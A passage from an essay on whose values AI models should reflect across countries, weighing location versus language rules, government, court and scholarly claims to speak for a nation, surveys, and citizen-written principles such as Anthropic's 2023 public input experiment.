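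For emigrants, it matters how a company decides which country a user belongs to. If it goes by location, as X did with the Grok posts it hid, a Turk in Berlin escapes Turkish restrictions and a German on holiday in Antalya comes under them. If it goes by language, the Turk in Berlin is still restricted when using Turkish. Models already do something like this by accident when they give answers friendlier to the Chinese government in Chinese, including to Chinese speakers who left China to get away from that government. Separate rules for each country also don't satisfy everyone who stays at home, because a believer may care what a critic reads in another country, as in Sen's paradox.

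### Who speaks for a country?

Letting each country decide doesn't settle which values a model should follow when the country's own officials disagree. In the United States, Colorado's legislature passed an AI law, and the FTC accused it of coercing companies into advancing "the state's ideological objectives". The FTC considers such a law void where it conflicts with federal rules. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 19 other states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia responded with a joint comment on the proposal. A company that wants its model's answers to reflect American views would have to choose which elected officials to follow.

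Governments usually speak for their countries' values because they can pass laws and block services. An elected government has a claim to set the law, but a weaker claim to describe what its citizens value. Turkish voters elected Erdogan's government, for example, but many voted against it. That claim is even weaker where criticism is a crime. Officials in Beijing decide what the Core Socialist Values require, and a citizen who disagrees with their interpretation of "freedom", one of those values, can't safely campaign for a different one.

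Courts and scholars have rival claims to speak for a country. A developer who wanted Pakistan's position on blasphemy could get different answers from the Supreme Court, the Federal Shariat Court and a Hanafi scholar.

Surveys are a useful check on all these spokesmen, because an official who calls a value traditional is making a claim about the population that researchers can test. They work less well where people fear the interviewer, and they can show that a population is divided but not what to do about it. Developers could also ask a cross-section of citizens to write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic turned statements and votes from about 1,000 Americans into a set of principles for training a model. An Egyptian version might include people like the woman who wants to stand for parliament, whom a ministry would probably leave out. But about one in six participants would share her view on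 whether men make better leaders, and the organisers would have to decide before the vote whether a majority could settle what the model tells her.
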